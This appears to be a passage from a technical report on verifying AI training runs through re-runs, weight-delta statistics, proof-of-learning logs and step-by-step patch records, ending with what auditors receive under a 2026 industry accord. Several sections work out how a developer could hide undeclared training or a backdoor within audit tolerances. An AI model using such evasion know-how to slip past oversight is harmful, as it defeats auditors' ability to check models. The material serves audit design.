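Shiromani's repeat of the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B is the best documented. The Allen Institute had published the stage's starting SFT checkpoint, 378,301 preference pairs and the training settings. He ran the stage twice, for 2,955 steps each time, with the data in two different random orders. Each run took 8.6 hours on two Nvidia H100 chips. He guessed one setting, assuming that the institute had not capped unusually large gradients.

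| Measure | Released model | Two re-runs |
|---|---|---|
| Relative displacement | 0.000852 | 0.000859 and 0.000855 |
| Weights unchanged in bf16 | 47.9% | 47.8% and 47.9% |
| Leverage | 1,452 | 1,447 and 1,504 |
| Effect relative to the same changes with random signs, in bf16 | 1,012 | 1,018 and 1,040 |

The displacement agrees within 1%, and the leverage (the effect on outputs compared with a random change of the same size) agrees within 4%. Before Shiromani rounded the re-runs to bf16, the figures in the last row were 1,118 and 1,157, so an auditor should convert a re-run to the release's number format before comparing them.

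Each of these figures summarises more than a billion weight changes in one number, so two runs can have the same figures but different weights. Mukherjee and colleagues compared two DPO runs that differed only in random seed and found that just 60.5% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other.

### What could fit inside the margin

Shiromani also ran versions of the recipe with deliberate errors, which shows what the summary figures can detect. He stopped these runs after 600 steps and compared their leverage with that of the faithful re-run at the same displacement.

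| What differed from the released recipe | Displacement after 600 steps | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum text length of 768 tokens instead of 2,048 | 0.00056 | within 4% |
| Different preference data | 0.00051 | 1.8 times lower |
| Different loss function | 0.00052 | 5.5–7.3 times lower |
| Different loss function and data | 0.00051 | 3.8–4.6 times lower |

Displacement was nearly the same in all four versions because they shared a learning rate, batch size and schedule. A matching displacement is therefore weak evidence that the developer used the declared data. Leverage revealed a wrong loss function or an entirely different dataset, but not a wrong text length. Replacing 1% of the preference pairs would probably shift leverage by much less than the 4% margin.

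A developer could also add an undeclared stage of training. If its delta points in an unrelated direction and is 14% as long as the declared one, the total is only 1% longer. An undeclared change of about 0.00012 would stay within a 1% margin, and Shiromani's GRPO run on a smaller model moved roughly that far in its first 25 steps at the lowest learning rate. The extra change could have a leverage of up to about 4,400 before the combined figure rose by 4%, whereas the RLVR stage of OLMo 2 1B had a leverage of only 563. A backdoor would be even easier to hide from a test on ordinary text.

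Honest runs can also fail such a test. In one of the runs with a different loss function, a gradient more than 20 times the usual size appeared at step 558. Afterwards, 1% of the text positions accounted for 93% of the measured effect on the outputs. An auditor who got such a re-run might accuse an honest developer.

Comparing the weights directly would be a stricter test, but only if the two runs follow nearly the same path. If two honest runs with different data orders produced deltas of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.5, the difference between their final weights would be as long as either delta, about seven times the length of the undeclared change above. Averaging many re-runs would reduce their noise, but not the noise in the released model, which the developer trained only once. The auditor therefore needs the original random seed and data order.

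### Why reinforcement learning is harder to repeat

DPO uses a fixed list of examples, so a re-run at least trains on the same text. In RLVR, the model generates the text it trains on, so a tiny difference early on can change the rest of the run.

Such differences arise because computers round after each addition, so the result depends on the order. Take 1 + 0.003 + 0.003 in bf16, where the next value above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding from left to right gives 1, because each addition rounds back down to 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.006, and 1.006 rounds up to 1.0078. Graphics chips split long sums among many parallel units, and the order can vary with the number of requests they are processing. The errors are much smaller in fp32 but don't disappear.

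To sample a token, a program draws a random number and picks the token whose share of the probability range contains that number. Suppose rounding differences change the chosen token once in 10,000 draws, even with the same random numbers. An answer of 5,000 tokens then has a 39% chance of containing at least one changed token, after which the rest of the answer may be completely different. In a training step with 512 answers, as in DeepSeek's run, about 200 would differ. A different answer can earn a different reward, which changes the advantages of the other answers in its group.

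Developers can remove much of this variation. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab reported that language models give varying answers to identical requests mainly because the order of operations depends on how many requests the server processes together. When the lab fixed the order, it got identical answers every time, though more slowly. Repeating a training run exactly would also require a fixed order in the gradient calculations and in the communication between chips.

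Timing is harder to control. In large runs, the machines that write the answers often work with an older version of the model than the one being trained. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a run spread across several locations in which sending a 32-billion-weight model to the answering machines took 14 minutes per round on average. Which version wrote each answer therefore depends partly on network speed, which no random seed can reproduce. Counting the changed weights wouldn't reveal the delay. When Miahi and Belilovsky refreshed the answers only every 32 steps, more than 98.5% of the bf16 values stayed the same from one step to the next.

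A developer could avoid the problem by saving every answer along with its reward and the version of the model that wrote it. An auditor could then repeat the weight updates on the saved answers without sampling new ones, much as in DPO. The auditor would also have to check that the answers are genuine. Text from a different model would often contain tokens that have a low probability under the recorded version. But a developer could sample many answers and keep only those that served an undeclared purpose, and each would pass this check. To catch this, the auditor would need to know in advance the random numbers used for sampling.

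### Proof-of-learning and its tolerance

Jia and colleagues proposed a general scheme for checking training in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The developer keeps a log of intermediate checkpoints, the data used between them and the training settings. A verifier repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next and measures how far the result is from the logged version. In the notation of *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), a log is valid if every entry satisfies

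$$d\big(\theta_{i+1},\, g(\theta_i, x_i)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $g$ repeats the training on data $x_i$, starting from checkpoint $\theta_i$, and $d$ is a distance between sets of weights. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ allows for differences between chips and between software versions.

The scheme was meant mainly to settle who had trained a model, and to catch faulty machines when many parties train one together. A thief who copies a model has no log of its training, and faking a convincing one should take about as much computation as training the model. In an audit, the developer did train the model but may have done something extra, so the tolerance matters much more. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that a distance reduces a huge number of differences to one number, so several checkpoints can fall within the same tolerance.

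RLVR changes the weights so little that a check with a loose tolerance could accept a model that had no RLVR at all. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.1% of the weights' norm, the checkpoint from before Tülu 3 8B's RLVR stage would pass as the result of that stage, because the stage moved the weights by only 0.07%. Allowing each weight to differ by one bf16 step would be little better, since about two thirds of the weights that changed in that stage moved by exactly one step.

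A tolerance based on how far each segment of training moves the weights is more sensible, but small errors can still add up. Suppose a developer logs a 400-step run in 40 segments that each move the weights by a distance $s$, and the verifier accepts errors of up to $0.1s$ per segment. If the segments point in unrelated directions, honest training moves the weights about $\sqrt{40}\,s$, or $6.3s$, in total. A dishonest developer could add a push of $0.1s$ in the same direction every time, which would move the weights by $4s$ and still pass every check. Bit-for-bit repetition would prevent this, because the tolerance could then be zero.

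Verifiers can save computing time by repeating only some segments. If the developer cheated in half of the 40 segments, repeating four at random would catch it about 95% of the time, assuming that each repeat reliably exposes cheating. If the developer cheated in only one segment, the chance is 10%.

Later research found more fundamental problems with proof-of-learning. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that Fang and colleagues demonstrated "systemic vulnerabilities" in the method in 2023, and that fixing them depends on a better understanding of optimization. It also describes an alternative that checks whether a model is nearly as accurate as the best possible one. This check could catch a lazy developer, but an accurate model can still contain a backdoor.

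Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, shifted the aim from proving that someone did the training to proving which data they used. In their scheme, the developer verifiably commits to a random seed, which makes it harder to try many seeds and keep a convenient result. A second test checks whether a checkpoint fits recent training examples unusually well, as it should, because models temporarily overfit to data they have just seen. The researchers report that their methods caught a wide variety of attacks, including every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature.

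The overfitting test can support a claim that training included a particular example. An auditor looking for undeclared training needs evidence that the developer used only the declared data, and can't run the test on examples the auditor doesn't have. The signal may also be weaker in RLVR, where learning rates are low and the model already assigns fairly high probability to its own answers.

### Keeping a record of every step

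Sparse weight changes could make a detailed training log much cheaper, because the developer could save only the patches that Miahi and Belilovsky send between machines. At about 140 megabytes per patch for a 7-billion-weight model, a complete record of 400 steps would need

$$400 \times 140\ \text{MB} = 56\ \text{GB} \quad\text{instead of}\quad 400 \times 14\ \text{GB} = 5.6\ \text{TB}$$

or about 43 gigabytes at the average patch size in their live system. Using the patches for audits is an extrapolation from their work. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 10,400 steps would take about 140 terabytes if the same share of weights changed at each step.

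With the patches and the starting checkpoint, an auditor could rebuild every bf16 version of the model exactly and confirm that the last one matches the release. The auditor could also look for jumps that the declared training can't explain. At a learning rate of 0.000003, the largest possible Adam step is about 0.00003 at PyTorch's default settings, while neighbouring bf16 values near 0.02 are 0.000122 apart. A weight of that size can therefore move by at most one bf16 value per step. If a patch moved it by two, either somebody edited the weights or the declared learning rate is wrong.

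A slow, malicious change would pass this test, because the patches don't record why the weights changed. They also leave out the fp32 master weights and Adam's two running averages, which the auditor needs to repeat a step exactly. One copy of the model takes 30.5 gigabytes in fp32, so the master weights and the two averages take about 92 gigabytes together. Saving them every 50 steps would add roughly 730 gigabytes over the run. The auditor could then restart training from any saved point and compare the next 50 steps with the patches.

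The answers take far less space, about 4 gigabytes for 400 steps at 512 answers per step, 5,000 tokens per answer and four bytes per token. The developer should also give an outside party a hash of each patch and each batch of answers as the run proceeds, because otherwise the developer could replace parts of the record later.

### Whether the weights reveal the method

An auditor with no training record might still try to check the declared method from the direction of the weight delta. Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, tested how much that direction depends on the method. They trained Qwen3-4B with six methods on the same set of a larger model's answers to about 40,000 mathematics problems. Each run trained LoRA adapters on the attention layers only. For comparison, they also ran ordinary GRPO.

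| Method | How it uses the answers | Cosine similarity to the SFT delta |
|---|---|---|
| RFT | Imitates only the correct ones | 0.98 |
| RIFT | Weights each answer by its reward | 0.97 |
| Offline GRPO | Uses advantages within each group | 0.74 |
| DFT | Weights each token by its current probability | 0.57 |
| DPO | Compares correct and incorrect answers | 0.06 |
| Ordinary GRPO | Replaces them with the model's own answers | 0.03 |

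The difference between the two versions of GRPO suggests that the source of the text affects the direction of the weight change more than the advantage formula does. SFT, RFT and RIFT, however, produced almost the same weight change, so an auditor could hardly tell from it whether a developer had discarded incorrect answers before training.

These figures come from runs with the same random seed. When Nikolich and colleagues repeated a method with a different seed, the similarity between the two deltas was only 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest, so an honest repeat of SFT could look about as unrelated to the original as DPO does. They attribute this to LoRA's random initialization, so the seed may matter less in full training. Changing the learning rate tenfold gave a similarity of about 0.55, roughly the same as switching from SFT to DFT.

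Comparing only the main direction that each delta adds to a layer's output gave more stable results. The similarity was 0.99 across seeds and 0.11 between DPO and the other offline methods. An auditor could use this to distinguish DPO from SFT if the reference runs start from the same checkpoint and use similar settings.

Recognising reinforcement learning is harder, because its deltas needn't resemble each other. The deltas from ordinary GRPO and from DAPO, a close variant, had a similarity of −0.16. A delta unrelated to SFT is therefore evidence against SFT, but it doesn't show which method the developer used instead.

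The order of training stages matters too. *GRRR* (2026) compared how SFT and reinforcement learning rotate the main components of each weight matrix. When reinforcement learning followed SFT, the two rotations were nearly at right angles or slightly opposed. When the two methods each started from the same base model, their rotations were much more alike. An auditor who compared a delta with references from the wrong starting point could therefore mistake a difference in order for a difference in method.

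### What outside auditors will receive

To repeat part of an RLVR run, an auditor needs the checkpoints and optimizer states from the start and end of that part, and the prompts, answers and rewards in between. The auditor also needs the training code, the random seeds and enough computing power of the right kind. Companies could provide all of this on their own premises, without releasing the weights.

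They have so far promised much less. On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, and none of the published deadlines concerns access to weights, checkpoints or training records.

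The accord asks auditors to assess whether a company's safety controls work, which they could do without examining the changes in a model's weights. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. Her firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right that two companies could meet the same commitment with very different levels of scrutiny.

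Earlier outside assessments give some idea of what companies are willing to share. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw chains of thought. That access helps an evaluator study how a model behaves, but repeating the model's training requires the records described above.

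Evaluators who work inside a company could collect those records as training happens. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they would welcome outside evaluators, and The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, that sets conditions for such an arrangement. If a company doesn't save the sampled answers and optimizer state during a run, auditors hired under the accord who arrive afterwards can't recover them from the finished weights.
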